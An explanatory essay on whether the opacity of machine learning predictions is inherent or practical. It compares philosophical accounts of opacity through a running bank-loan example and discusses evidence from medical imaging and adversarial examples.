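# Is the opacity of machine learning predictions inherent or practical, and what can explanations convey to people?

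## What makes a prediction opaque

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The result is a model, a function that takes an input, such as the details of a loan application, and returns a prediction, such as the chance that the applicant will default. Many models are opaque, which means that people have difficulty knowing and understanding why the models give the outputs they do. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) proposed this definition for computer simulations and treats opacity as a matter of degree. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about the source of the difficulty, which affects how much people can expect from an explanation. The difficulty may come from mathematics or the limits of human minds, or only from the limits of the tools, time and money that people have at present.

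### A loan rule and a loan network

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will default. One model it could use has three lines:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, predict default.
2. If the repayments would take more than 30 per cent of the applicant's income, predict default.
3. Otherwise, predict repayment.

A model's parameters are the numbers chosen during training. This model has two, the one-year window and the 30 per cent limit. Training could be as simple as trying many pairs of values on a file of old loans and keeping the pair that makes the fewest mistakes.

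The bank could use a neural network for the same job. Suppose the network takes twenty facts about each applicant, written as numbers, and passes them through two layers of a hundred units each to a single output unit. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. For example, a unit with two inputs, 0.4 for income and 1 for missed payments, weights of −1.2 and 2.1, and a bias of −0.5 computes −0.48 + 2.1 − 0.5 and passes on 1.12. The second layer does the same with the results of the first, and the output unit turns what it receives into a number between 0 and 1, which the bank treats as the probability of default. This network has 12,301 parameters, which are its weights and biases.

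Nobody picks their values by hand. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure. The weights start at random values, and a learning algorithm then adjusts them step by step. A loss function measures how far the network's predictions fall from the known outcomes in the training data. For each weight the algorithm computes the slope of the loss, that is, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight the other way:

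new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that the engineers choose. After many such steps, they test the network on loans not used in training. If it predicts those well, the bank starts using it.

The bank can read everything in the finished network. The parameters fill seven pages at 2,000 numbers to a page. Anyone who has the file for a much larger model can read it just as fully. weights.press' *The Chinese Room* gives instructions for running GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, with pencil and calculator, using eighty volumes that contain all 117 million of its parameters. The Decoder's *Developer squeezes entire GPT-2 AI model into a single Excel spreadsheet* describes how the developer Ishan Anand fitted GPT-2's 124 million parameters into a spreadsheet of about 1.2 gigabytes.

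For this reason Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, calls neural networks "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense. But people generally cannot interpret the mathematical expression. They cannot translate it into statements about what it describes (incomes, debts and habits, in the bank's case) that would let them see how its parts work together to produce the output.

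### Access, explanation and understanding

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant, who asks why. If the bank used the three-line rule, a clerk can answer that the repayments would take 34 per cent of the applicant's income and the limit is 30. That answer is both a line of the model and the reason for its output, and the applicant understands it immediately. Access to the model, an explanation of its output and a person's understanding all come at once here, so it is easy to treat them as one thing.

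Access, explanation and understanding are separate in the case of the network. Access means being able to read the parameters and run the model. An explanation states why the model gave this output, and it is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model does. Understanding is something the applicant has or lacks after hearing the explanation.

European law already depends on these distinctions. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that whoever runs such a system must explain, in terms the customer can follow, how it actually used their data. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court suggested a more modest explanation, such as telling the customer how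 much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

The pencil-and-paper version of GPT-1 shows that access to every step of a model's computation can explain little about its output. Computing one token (a word or a piece of a word) takes about 116 million arithmetic operations. At the pace assumed in the weights.press booklet, one multiplication every five seconds for eight hours a day, this would take about 55 years; the booklet's figure of 201 days is an arithmetic error. The loan network needs only 12,100 multiplications, which would take a little over two working days. In both cases, the person would get the correct output but have, in the booklet's words, "no idea why".

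### Three sources of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), distinguished three reasons why people fail to understand machine learning systems. The first is secrecy, where a company or state conceals how its system works to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code or follow the mathematics. The third is a mismatch between the way machine learning optimises, over a great many dimensions at once, and the scale and style of human reasoning.

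Secrecy and lack of skill have known remedies. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, a firm that claims a trade secret must still show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A bank that lacks expertise can hire an engineer. But even with all seven pages of parameters and unlimited permission to study them, the engineer would still not have an answer to the refused applicant's question. Training adjusted those 12,301 numbers jointly to lower the loss, and no step in the procedure pushes any of them towards a concept people use when they think about debt. Only this mismatch remains after full disclosure to a competent reader, so it alone raises the question of whether opacity is inherent. That question is still open, because someone may yet find a good way to translate the parameters into concepts people use.

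Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. If a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, its user would have "a mountain of computer tape" but no way to recognise turbulence or temperature from the tape alone. Physicists already have those concepts from other theories and can look for them in the tape. People who examine the inside of a neural network may have no ready-made concepts to look for.

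### Humphreys's two definitions

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined two kinds of opacity in his writing on computer simulations, and his definitions became a common starting point for work on machine learning too. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if, at t, X does not know at least one epistemically relevant element of the process. It is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if knowing all of those elements is "impossible, given the nature of X".

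The definitions apply to a process, so equations and algorithms are not opaque in themselves, as San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. In the bank's case, "opaque" describes the run that turns one application into a probability of 0.73, not the printed list of parameters.

Opacity is also relative to an agent and a time. The same run can be more opaque to the applicant than to the engineer, and the engineer may know more next year. Ordinary epistemic opacity can therefore end when an agent learns enough about the process, but essential opacity cannot, because it depends on what the agent is capable of knowing, which San Pedro takes to be fixed. He describes this as a lower bound on opacity, meaning that study may bring an agent closer to full knowledge of the process, but not all the way.

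The word "all" sets a strict standard, since one unknown element is enough for opacity. Humphreys notes that readers who want definitions of partial opacity can construct their own.

The hardest phrase to interpret is "epistemically relevant elements". Humphreys lets its meaning vary with the kind of process, and gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Beisbart objects that this leaves unclear both which elements count and what it takes to know them. If the relevant elements of the loan network are its multiplications, a patient clerk can check them all in two days, and the network is not essentially opaque to that clerk. But if they include what each unit's value stands for, doing the arithmetic does not help the clerk learn what those values mean.

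### Three meanings of "cannot"

According to *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), Humphreys uses "impossible" to mean practically impossible given an agent's limited time, money and computing power, not logically impossible. Humphreys's own text supports this reading. He writes that no human or group of humans can "in practice" reproduce or understand most simulations, and he grants that even this "essential" opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that computers now solve numerically.

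The phrase "in principle" can mislead in a similar way. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle and holds that virtually all machine learning systems trained on large datasets have both. But it describes a system as opaque in principle when no human, user or developer, may be in a position to understand it, which applies whether the barrier is mathematical or psychological.

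The claim that nobody can understand why the loan network refuses the applicants it does can mean three things. It may mean that a short, exact account is mathematically impossible. Every rule that agrees with the network on all possible applicants might be hundreds of pages long, for example, which would be a fact about the function however clever the reader. The claim may instead mean that human cognition is the obstacle. In that case an exact account exists, but it has forty conditions, each of which changes the effect of the others, and no person can keep them in mind together, though a different kind of reader could. Or the claim may mean only that present methods and resources fall short. A one-page account exists that a person could follow, but the bank has not found it or will not pay for the search.

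Opacity is inherent if no improvement in tools, time or effort would remove it, whether because of mathematics or human limits. It is practical if it comes from present tools, cost, time, skill or secrecy. A failed attempt to explain a model does little to show whether the barrier is mathematical, cognitive or practical, since all three would make failure likely. Showing that a barrier is mathematical requires a proof, and showing that it is cognitive requires evidence about what people can hold in mind and work through. One successful explanation is enough to show that a supposed barrier was practical.

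The readings can also combine. If every exact account of the network is provably at least three hundred pages long, that length is a barrier to understanding only for a reader who cannot take in three hundred pages and needs an exact account rather than an approximate one.

### Where understanding can fail

Problems at several stages can keep an applicant from understanding why their application was refused, and fixing one problem may not help with another.

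Opacity can start with the input. One of the network's twenty facts might be the hour at which the applicant filled in the form. If the hour helps to predict default, training may give it weight, although no loan officer would have thought of it. The applicant could then receive an accurate explanation of the refusal and still find it baffling.

Prediction opacity means not knowing why a trained model gives a particular output for a particular input. The network's two hundred intermediate values have no names, and the engineers have no guarantee that any of them corresponds to something like "overstretched" or "unreliable". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that Humphreys later described the opacity of neural networks as "representational". The paper adds that the features a machine constructs may track quantities with no clear meaning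 for scientists in the field.

Learning opacity, a separate difficulty, means not knowing how training produced the model's parameters and behaviour. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine learning course often write the central algorithm themselves. But knowing the update rule does not let anyone foresee where thousands of updates will lead. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by Koh and Liang in which a change to a single training image, too slight to see, flipped the trained network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. They conclude that learning opacity comes from the dynamics of training, not from lack of access or cognitive limits, and that some of it may be irreducible, because removing the sensitivity would change how networks learn. Their argument is stronger on the sensitivity than on the irreducibility, since a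 system can be sensitive in its details and still have a simpler description at a coarser grain. They name the search for such a description as a promising route.

Even if engineers understood the computation and the training, they would have to shorten what they know before a customer could use it. Many explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after training without changing the model. Such a method might identify low income as the main reason for refusing an applicant. That may be true for most similar applicants but wrong for this one, if the hour on the form was the deciding factor.

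Finally, the applicant has to understand the explanation. An applicant who is truthfully told that income was the main reason may assume that a small raise would reverse the decision. They may then reapply with the raise and be refused again, because the network weighs income against debts that the explanation left out.

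## Competing accounts of opacity and what each implies

Philosophers often disagree about whether the opacity of the same machines is inherent, partly because they mean different things by "opacity". A scientist who can't check a computation because it is too long needs a different remedy from one who has no concept for what a network has learned. Most accounts start from Humphreys's definition but differ over which elements of a process are relevant and what it takes to know them.

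### Computations too long to check

In 1976 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a shared border match. They used a computer to show that each of more than 1,000 configurations has a property called reducibility, because no person could do this by hand in a reasonable time. As Beisbart recounts, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand. Tymoczko argued in 1979 that Appel and Haken's proof was not surveyable because it relied on a computer for this step.

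Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations. They treat the run of a program as a justification for its output, much as the steps of a proof justify a theorem. On their account, a process is opaque to an agent who "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps of the justification. The computer may produce and discard the steps too fast for anyone to follow, or a person may have a full record and still be unable to check it. Someone who knows how a processor's circuits work can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", so that run is not opaque to them. Doing the same for most scientific programs would take too long.

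Humphreys's definition of essential opacity depends on what "impossible" means, and Durán and Formanek take it to mean impossible for people with finite time, space and mental capacity. They reject logical impossibility because there is no contradiction in supposing that somebody checks every step of a very long run. They also reject a reading based on the essence of human beings, which would need someone to decree what that essence is, and one based on physical possibility, which would depend on the choice of physical theory. By their standard, most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, and this opacity is inherent and caused by human limits.

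On this account, a refusal by the bank's loan network is surveyable, and so not essentially opaque, because a clerk could check its arithmetic in days. This holds even though the clerk would not learn the reason for the refusal. A single token from GPT-1 is essentially opaque only because its arithmetic would take 55 years.

If nobody can survey most simulations, it may seem that nobody is justified in believing their results. Durán and Formanek answer with *computational reliabilism*, the view that researchers may believe a result if it comes from a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time. They list four grounds for calling a simulation reliable:

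- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations
- robustness, where models built in different ways agree
- a record of past successes and failures
- expert judgement, which they consider the weakest

By the same reasoning, tests on old loans might justify the bank's trust in the network's predictions even if nobody there can explain any of them.

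Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, extend this argument to machine learning. Astronomers who image black holes with radio telescopes collect data faster than they can analyse it, and machine learning could speed up the analysis. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust an opaque method when other methods independently check its results, and then have little need for an interpretable one. But they find that the simulations of hot plasma used to model the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way are also opaque, which limits what astronomers could safely infer from a model trained on them. This example illustrates a difficulty Durán and Formanek acknowledge, which is that whatever shows a simulation to be reliable must itself be reliable, and they do not say where that chain ends.

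The philosopher Paul Teller argued against Tymoczko that Appel and Haken did survey every configuration, using a computer as their instrument. If a checking program counts as part of the person who checks, very few computations are unsurveyable. Durán and Formanek avoid this result because their version of essential opacity concerns a human agent with human capacities. It is less clear that this is the right agent to consider, since scientists almost never work without computers.

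### Checking every step without understanding

Beisbart raises a dilemma for Humphreys's original definition. If we divide a climate simulation into large steps, such as "compute the state of the atmosphere on 1 March", the steps are clearly relevant but few enough that a scientist can know their results, so the simulation does not count as opaque. If we divide it into single additions and multiplications, nobody can know all of them, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant, and if they are not, the simulation again does not count as opaque.

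Durán and Formanek's version avoids the dilemma because no person can check the whole computation by hand, however it is divided up. Beisbart objects that their version merely restates the familiar engineering problem of verification and leaves out most of what people mean by opacity. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked them all. Susan may know that a variable exceeded 1 at one step, and that this variable and two others had certain values just before, without grasping that those earlier values are the reason. She also may not know what would have happened if one of the values had been different. Durán and Formanek could reply that they set out to analyse justification and that Susan's belief in the result is fully justified. That reply is fair, but in making it they would concede that a person can overcome opacity in their sense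 and still have the refused applicant's question.

Beisbart defines opacity as the difficulty that average scientists have in knowing and understanding why an outcome arose when they know the model and have just run it for the first time. It is often easy to know why a simulation produced its outcome. For example, the HadCM3 climate model of the British Met Office predicted that average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can explain this result by the starting conditions, the physical assumptions in the model and the fact that the program solves the equations well enough, without following the electrons in the hardware or the individual calculations.

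Understanding why is much harder, because it includes the ability to reason about similar cases. A scientist who understood the 0.44 metres could infer how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or which changes in the starting conditions would bring it down to 0.32. Hardly anyone can do this for a climate model, whether they reason about the hardware, the computations or the simulated climate. (Trained networks are in one respect worse off than simulations. HadCM3 has equations that describe an ocean and an atmosphere, but nobody gave the loan network any equations about how people fall into debt, so even the easy explanation is missing.)

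One could object that scientists can change the cloud assumptions and run the program again. Beisbart replies that this takes a lot of computing time. Simulating one month of climate with a low-resolution version of HadCM3 takes about four hours on one processor of a type he cites, so simulating 400 years would take about 800 days. He also doubts that scientists would learn more from many reruns than rough regularities, such as that rainfall increases with some parameter.

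The reply about the amount of computation does not apply to the loan network. An ordinary laptop can compute one of its predictions in a fraction of a second, so the bank can quickly find out whether an extra €200 of monthly income would have changed the decision. The reply about rough regularities still applies, because there are too many possible applicants to check. If each of the twenty facts about an applicant could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁰ possible applicants, and a machine that made a million predictions a second would need about three million years to go through them. The bank can rerun the network to learn about particular applicants, but someone still has to find the pattern in the results.

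Beisbart treats opacity as a matter of degree and rejects defining it as an impossibility, because then it could never be overcome. San Pedro also argues for degrees but stays closer to Humphreys. For San Pedro, a simulation's opacity depends on how scientists build and use it, but human limits set a minimum. This makes the minimum inherent and any opacity above it practical. Neither author offers a unit for measuring opacity, so their accounts can support the claim that one method is more opaque than another, but not claims about how close people are to the minimum.

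### Opacity from poor design

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, argues that opacity in large programs comes from how developers build them, not from their size. Developers manage complexity by dividing a program into components with clear boundaries, so they can understand, test and repair each one separately. Programs become opaque when developers skip this step or patch problems with code that nobody fully understands. Newman denies that anyone needs to trace every possible path through a well-designed program.

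The evidence comes from a study of software defects by Li and colleagues, which Newman describes in *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity* (2015). The study examined a large commercial system that went through six releases in 17 years. Defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects within one component, and they were six to eight times more likely to survive into the next release. About 80 per cent of these multi-component defects were concentrated in 20 per cent of the components. The study measured repairs, not understanding, so it supports Newman indirectly, but it suggests that much of the trouble with large programs comes from how their parts interact and that developers can find the worst places.

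Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering creates opacity of its own. Software engineers deliberately hide the details of one component from the people who work on another, so a programmer may be unable to connect a line of code with what happens in the machine. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that design can remove all opacity, but a weaker one to Newman, who can say that the programmer does not need the hidden details.

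Newman's remedy is harder to apply to a trained network. The bank's engineers can write tidy code for loading the data and running the training, but they don't assign a function to any of the network's two hundred units, and training doesn't confine each part of the task to one part of the network. To follow Newman's advice, engineers would have to build networks whose parts have separate functions or find such parts after training.

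### Opaque to whom?

Carlos Zednik, the philosopher who wrote *Solving the Black Box Problem*, shifts attention from the machine to the people who deal with it. He uses a loan system as his example and borrows a list of six roles from Tomsett and colleagues:

- creators, who develop and maintain the system
- operators, such as the clerks who type in applications
- executors, the staff who make decisions based on the output
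- decision-subjects, here the applicants
- data-subjects, the past borrowers whose records went into training
- examiners, such as regulators

People in different roles need to know different things about a system. A clerk has to know what kind of value to enter in the income field and which output to pass on, while a developer has to know which internal variables to change when the system makes mistakes.

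Zednik counts an element of a system as epistemically relevant to an agent if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the output. The loan network's parameters may meet that test for a developer but not for an applicant, who could read all seven pages without finding anything to cite. A system can therefore be transparent to one person and opaque to another, depending on whether each knows the elements that suit their task.

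On Zednik's account, opacity is therefore mostly practical. He takes Humphreys's "impossible" to mean a practical limit, so methods that help people use their time, money and computing power more efficiently can make some of what was impossible possible. He allows that a few systems may stay opaque even after the most powerful methods have been applied, but he does not try to say which.

An account that depends so heavily on who is asking might make opacity too easy to remove. Beisbart objects that, on a similar reading of Humphreys, a process would stop being opaque to anyone who did not care about its elements. Zednik has a good answer, because he ties relevance to what a person's role requires, not to their curiosity. A regulator with no interest in the loan network, for example, still has to know whether it discriminates.

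Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects instead that accounts in Humphreys's tradition explain opacity by some shortcoming of the agent, such as lack of skill, poor practice or human nature. Alvarado argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the agent's limitations and does not change when they do. If so, some opacity would remain even with better methods for each kind of user. A proof that a certain function has no short description would fit Alvarado's claim well, since it would hold for every reader. Zednik could still reply that only some readers need a short description.

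### What the network has learned

The accounts so far apply to simulations at least as well as to machine learning. The philosopher Florian Boge argues that deep networks are opaque in an additional way. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* explains that Boge distinguishes not knowing *how* a model operates from not knowing *what* it represents. Scientists who write a simulation know what its variables stand for because they start from concepts of the thing they want to simulate. A deep network starts from data instead, and training may lead it to use features of the data that nobody had noticed.

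Two experiments in particle physics show the difference. In 2014 Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson trained several kinds of model to pick out collisions that produced a new particle. Some versions received only basic measurements, such as the momentum of each track. Others also received quantities that physicists had constructed from those measurements, such as the mass of a particle that had decayed before it reached the detector. The extra quantities helped the older kinds of model a lot but the deep networks only a little, apparently because the deep networks had already extracted much of the same information from the basic measurements.

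Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2018), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, worked out which quantities a network was using by adjusting the data so that one physical quantity no longer carried any information, then measuring how much worse the network became. For one hypothetical particle, the network could no longer tell the two kinds of collision apart once the mass was removed. For another, it could still do so to some extent until the researchers also removed a quantity related to the angles of the outgoing particles. They learned what the network relied on without examining its weights, which supports Boge's view that the two questions are separate.

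The same experiment could be turned against Boge, since it shows that people can find out what a network has learned. Boge's answer is that researchers interpret networks with concepts they already have. Both experiments used simulated collisions, so the physicists understood the data in advance and knew which quantities to test. The difficult case would be a network that finds a real pattern for which physics has no concept. Michael Faraday's idea of magnetic lines of force took about two decades to develop fully, and Boge expects that some discoveries by networks could demand a change of that size or larger. This is a reason to expect long delays. It is not yet a reason to call the opacity inherent, because people did eventually arrive at Faraday's concept. (Søgaard, as Doboszewski and Elder note, divides the problem differently, into prediction opacity and a narrow form of learning opacity.)

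Emanuele Ratti reports in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that Humphreys reached a related view in his later work, calling the representations inside deep networks implicit and distributed. They are implicit because a reader has to infer what they refer to, often without a known method. They are distributed because many units represent one feature, while each unit also helps to represent many others. The bank's three-line rule has a line about repayments above 30 per cent of income. If the network uses anything similar, it may be spread over dozens of units that also respond to age, savings and the hour on the form.

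Humphreys and Ramón Alvarado asked whether some of these representations might be "permanently unknowable", but did not prove that any are. If some were, the limits of human concepts would make the opacity inherent. Beisbart adds that representations cannot fully explain opacity, citing Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Anyone can see what each cell stands for and learn the rule quickly, yet it is often very hard to understand why a particular pattern appears.

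Ratti objects that opaque representations matter only for some purposes. Biologists who study the genetics of cancer want to explain tumours by mechanisms, which are organised sets of parts and activities. Machine learning models in this field tend to predict better as they take in more features, but a mechanism with that many parts is too complicated for anyone to follow, so the models do not yield such explanations. Biologists also want to sort tumours into types, and opacity does not prevent this because they can compare the model's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements.

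Ratti also gives a reason not to be too reassured by this. He observes that researchers who adopt these models tend to shift towards the goals the models serve well, so they focus more on classifying and less on explaining. The bank is in a similar position. Opacity hardly affects its ability to predict defaults but makes it harder to answer a refused applicant, and a bank that cares mainly about defaults has little incentive to notice that problem.

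### Governing a system without opening it

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) goes further and argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. In Kroll's view, people who call a system inscrutable make a category error, because they blame the machinery for something that results from human choices and unequal power. Whoever deploys a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and others can ask for the reasons. They can examine its design, including what its developers wanted it to do, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. They can also examine its behaviour by comparing inputs with outputs and with what happens to people afterwards.

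In Kroll's example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes and so repay more often. Nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and reviewers should reject such a model whether or not they can trace its computations. Audits of a system's behaviour can be just as revealing. Journalists at ProPublica studied COMPAS, a system that American courts use to estimate a person's risk of being arrested again. They found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll concludes that a company that deploys a system without being able to show that it is adequate has committed malpractice, and should not be able to excuse itself by saying the system is too complex to understand.

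Ratti makes the compatible point that, in science, a network's internal representations are only one part of a machine learning project. People also choose the data and decide what counts as success, for instance whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm. They can explain and defend those choices however opaque the network is.

Kroll's argument is persuasive about responsibility, but it does less to show that anyone can understand a trained model's computation. Kroll grants that learned models are generally difficult to understand in this way, that software analysis has fundamental technical limits, and that no audit is guaranteed to uncover the whole mechanism. These limits, which other authors call opacity, can also matter for governance. Reviewers can easily reject a model that has an input labelled "clothing", but if a bank fed in photographs of applicants, they might have to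 examine the model's behaviour or internals carefully to discover that it relied on clothes.

Kroll would probably answer that explaining individual decisions is a poor substitute for good review. Computers can produce plausible explanations even for wrong outputs, and people tend to trust a machine's answers. An explanation given to one applicant does not show whether the bank treats groups fairly. Those are good reasons to demand audits and design records, but the applicant would still not learn from them why the bank refused the application.

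### Where the accounts disagree

Greif distinguishes three views of opacity. Some authors regard it as a technical problem that computational methods can solve, some as unavoidable in computation generally, and others as unavoidable only in certain kinds of AI. Greif traces much of the disagreement to two possible causes, complexity and universality.

If complexity is the cause, people can reduce opacity by simplifying the model or describing it at a higher level. Universality is a different obstacle. A digital computer can model a storm, a market or a borrower with the same few basic operations, so those operations do not resemble any of these things. Greif compares them to letters of the alphabet. A single brush stroke in a painting may depict a branch, but a single letter carries no meaning, and nobody could learn what a book is about from a list of its letters. Similarly, a reader cannot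 learn what a model represents from its multiplications alone, even if there are only a few. The reader has to bring in an interpretation from outside, and Greif thinks that for some models there may be none to find. The comparison also suggests some grounds for optimism, since people can understand books by reading words and sentences.

Newman and Zednik think opacity is largely a problem people can solve. Boge and the later Humphreys see a further difficulty specific to deep networks. Durán and Formanek are harder to place because they attribute opacity to the number of computational steps, a form of complexity, but hold that humans cannot overcome it. Beisbart and San Pedro place opacity on a scale from removable to unavoidable. Kroll rejects the question as most of the others ask it.

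These authors seldom say what evidence would change their verdicts, but each account implies some.

| Account | Is opacity inherent? | Evidence that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Durán and Formanek: nobody can survey the justification | Yes, because of human limits, when a computation is too long to check | A way to shorten such computations until a person can check them |
| Beisbart: it is difficult to know and understand why an outcome arose | A matter of degree, and people can sometimes overcome it | Proof that no method could enable people to reason about similar cases |
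| San Pedro: degrees of not knowing a process | A minimum is inherent, because of human limits; the rest is practical | Evidence that people can extend the capacities that set the minimum |
| Newman: developers have designed the software badly | No | Well-designed software that its own developers cannot understand |
| Zednik: a person lacks the knowledge their role requires | Mostly not | Proof that no faithful explanation could serve a particular role |
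| Boge: people do not know what a network has learned | Open; practical where people have or can invent the concepts | Repeated success, or a demonstrated limit, in explaining patterns that no existing theory covers |
| Humphreys's representational opacity, as Ratti reports it | Open; possibly yes, because of the limits of human concepts | A reliable translation of networks' representations into terms scientists can use |
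| Kroll: people choose to build or use systems in ways that prevent scrutiny | No, for the purposes of governance | A serious harm that neither design records nor audits could reveal |
| Greif: complexity, universality or both | Complexity may be removable; universality may not be | A method that recovers what a model represents from its computations alone |

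## How the information behind a machine's prediction differs from what people use

An explanation can match a model's computation exactly and still baffle people, if the model used information they would not have used themselves. Suppose an experienced loan officer and the bank's network consider the same application and reach opposite conclusions. The information behind those conclusions could differ in at least four ways:

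- The network may use a signal that the officer cannot perceive, such as a faint pattern spread over all twenty facts about the applicant.
- It may use something the officer can see but treats as irrelevant, such as the hour on the form.
- Both may use income and debts but give them different weights.
- The officer may know something that is missing from the data, for example that the applicant's employer is about to close.

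Most of the evidence comes from networks that classify images, because researchers can easily show a person and a network the same picture.

### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks that could tell a patient's race from an x-ray, which radiologists had assumed nobody could do. They used patients' self-reported race and treated race as a social category, not a biological one.

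They measured success by the area under the curve, or AUC. For Black patients, the AUC is the share of all possible pairs of one Black patient and one other patient in which the network gives the Black patient the higher score. Suppose it gives three Black patients 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two other patients 0.6 and 0.2. The Black patient scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

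On chest x-rays, the networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99. When the researchers tested them on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data, the figure was still 0.96 to 0.98. They then checked whether some familiar difference between the groups could account for this:

- Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, while image models tested within groups of similar body-mass index reached 0.92 to 0.99.
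- The patients' diagnoses alone gave at most 0.61.
- Age, sex, disease and body build together gave at most 0.65.
- Clipping the brightest parts of the image, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC at about 0.95.

In one control, training on a dataset with the same distribution of diseases in each group lowered the AUC to 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the other checks suggest.

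The signal also survived severe damage to the images. A ninth of the picture was usually almost as good as the whole. Networks still did well on images that the researchers had filtered until only fine detail remained, although the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that these were x-rays. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate any feature responsible. (Networks can also tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina.)

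Researchers have explained part of this result since 2022. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each x-ray to a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. Shuffling the pixels would leave these counts unchanged. A model given only the counts reached an AUC of 0.77, well below that of models given the full images, but enough to show that some of the signal has nothing to do with the shape of anything in the body.

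Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, located the signal in heart scans more precisely. They trained networks to predict race from magnetic resonance images of 218 Black and 218 White people, matched for age and sex. Guessing would be right half the time. The networks were right 95.9 per cent of the time with whole images, 91.3 per cent with only the heart blurred, and 55.4 per cent with images cropped tightly around the heart, so the information lay almost entirely outside the heart. Heat maps of the regions that most affected the output highlighted the fat under the skin and artefacts from the scanner, such as faint echoes of the skin. The Black participants had a slightly higher average body-mass index, which may account for some of the signal in the fat.

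People can learn about a signal they cannot perceive. Radiologists still cannot see a patient's race in a scan, and no amount of effort will let people perceive a slight shift in the distribution of greys across a whole image. But they can detect the shift by counting the pixels and reading a chart. The limit on perception is inherent in people, but the resulting gap in knowledge has so far proved at least partly practical.

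Whether models that diagnose disease use race is a separate question. Gichoya and colleagues thought that they appeared to, because earlier studies had found such models less accurate for some racial groups. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, are more cautious, citing Glocker and colleagues' finding that networks trained to diagnose disease contained about as much information about race as a network trained on everyday photographs. This suggests that diagnosis relied on race little or not at all. An explanation of a prediction has to cover what the model used, and finding a signal in the input, or even inside the network, does not show that the model used it to make the prediction.

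### Patterns too faint to see

Signals that people cannot perceive may be common in ordinary photographs too. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. If an attacker changes each pixel in a photograph of a dog by an amount too small to notice, a network that classified the original correctly may classify the altered one as a cat.

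Many researchers regarded such mistakes as a kind of malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that the alterations change patterns that really do help to tell dogs from cats. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is zero. The label *y* is +1 for one class, say dogs, and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if

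average of *y* × *f*(*x*) > 0

which means that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an adversary adds the worst change *δ* from some permitted set, so that *f*(*x*) becomes *f*(*x* + *δ*). A feature that is useful but fails this second test is non-robust.

A feature can easily be non-robust if it adds up tiny contributions from many places. Suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and a feature adds half of them and subtracts the other half in a fixed pattern. If the total is usually about +40 for dogs and −40 for cats, the feature separates the two classes well, though nobody would notice the difference by looking. An adversary who shifts every pixel in a dog photograph by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by 100, from +40 to −60, and the picture looks the same.

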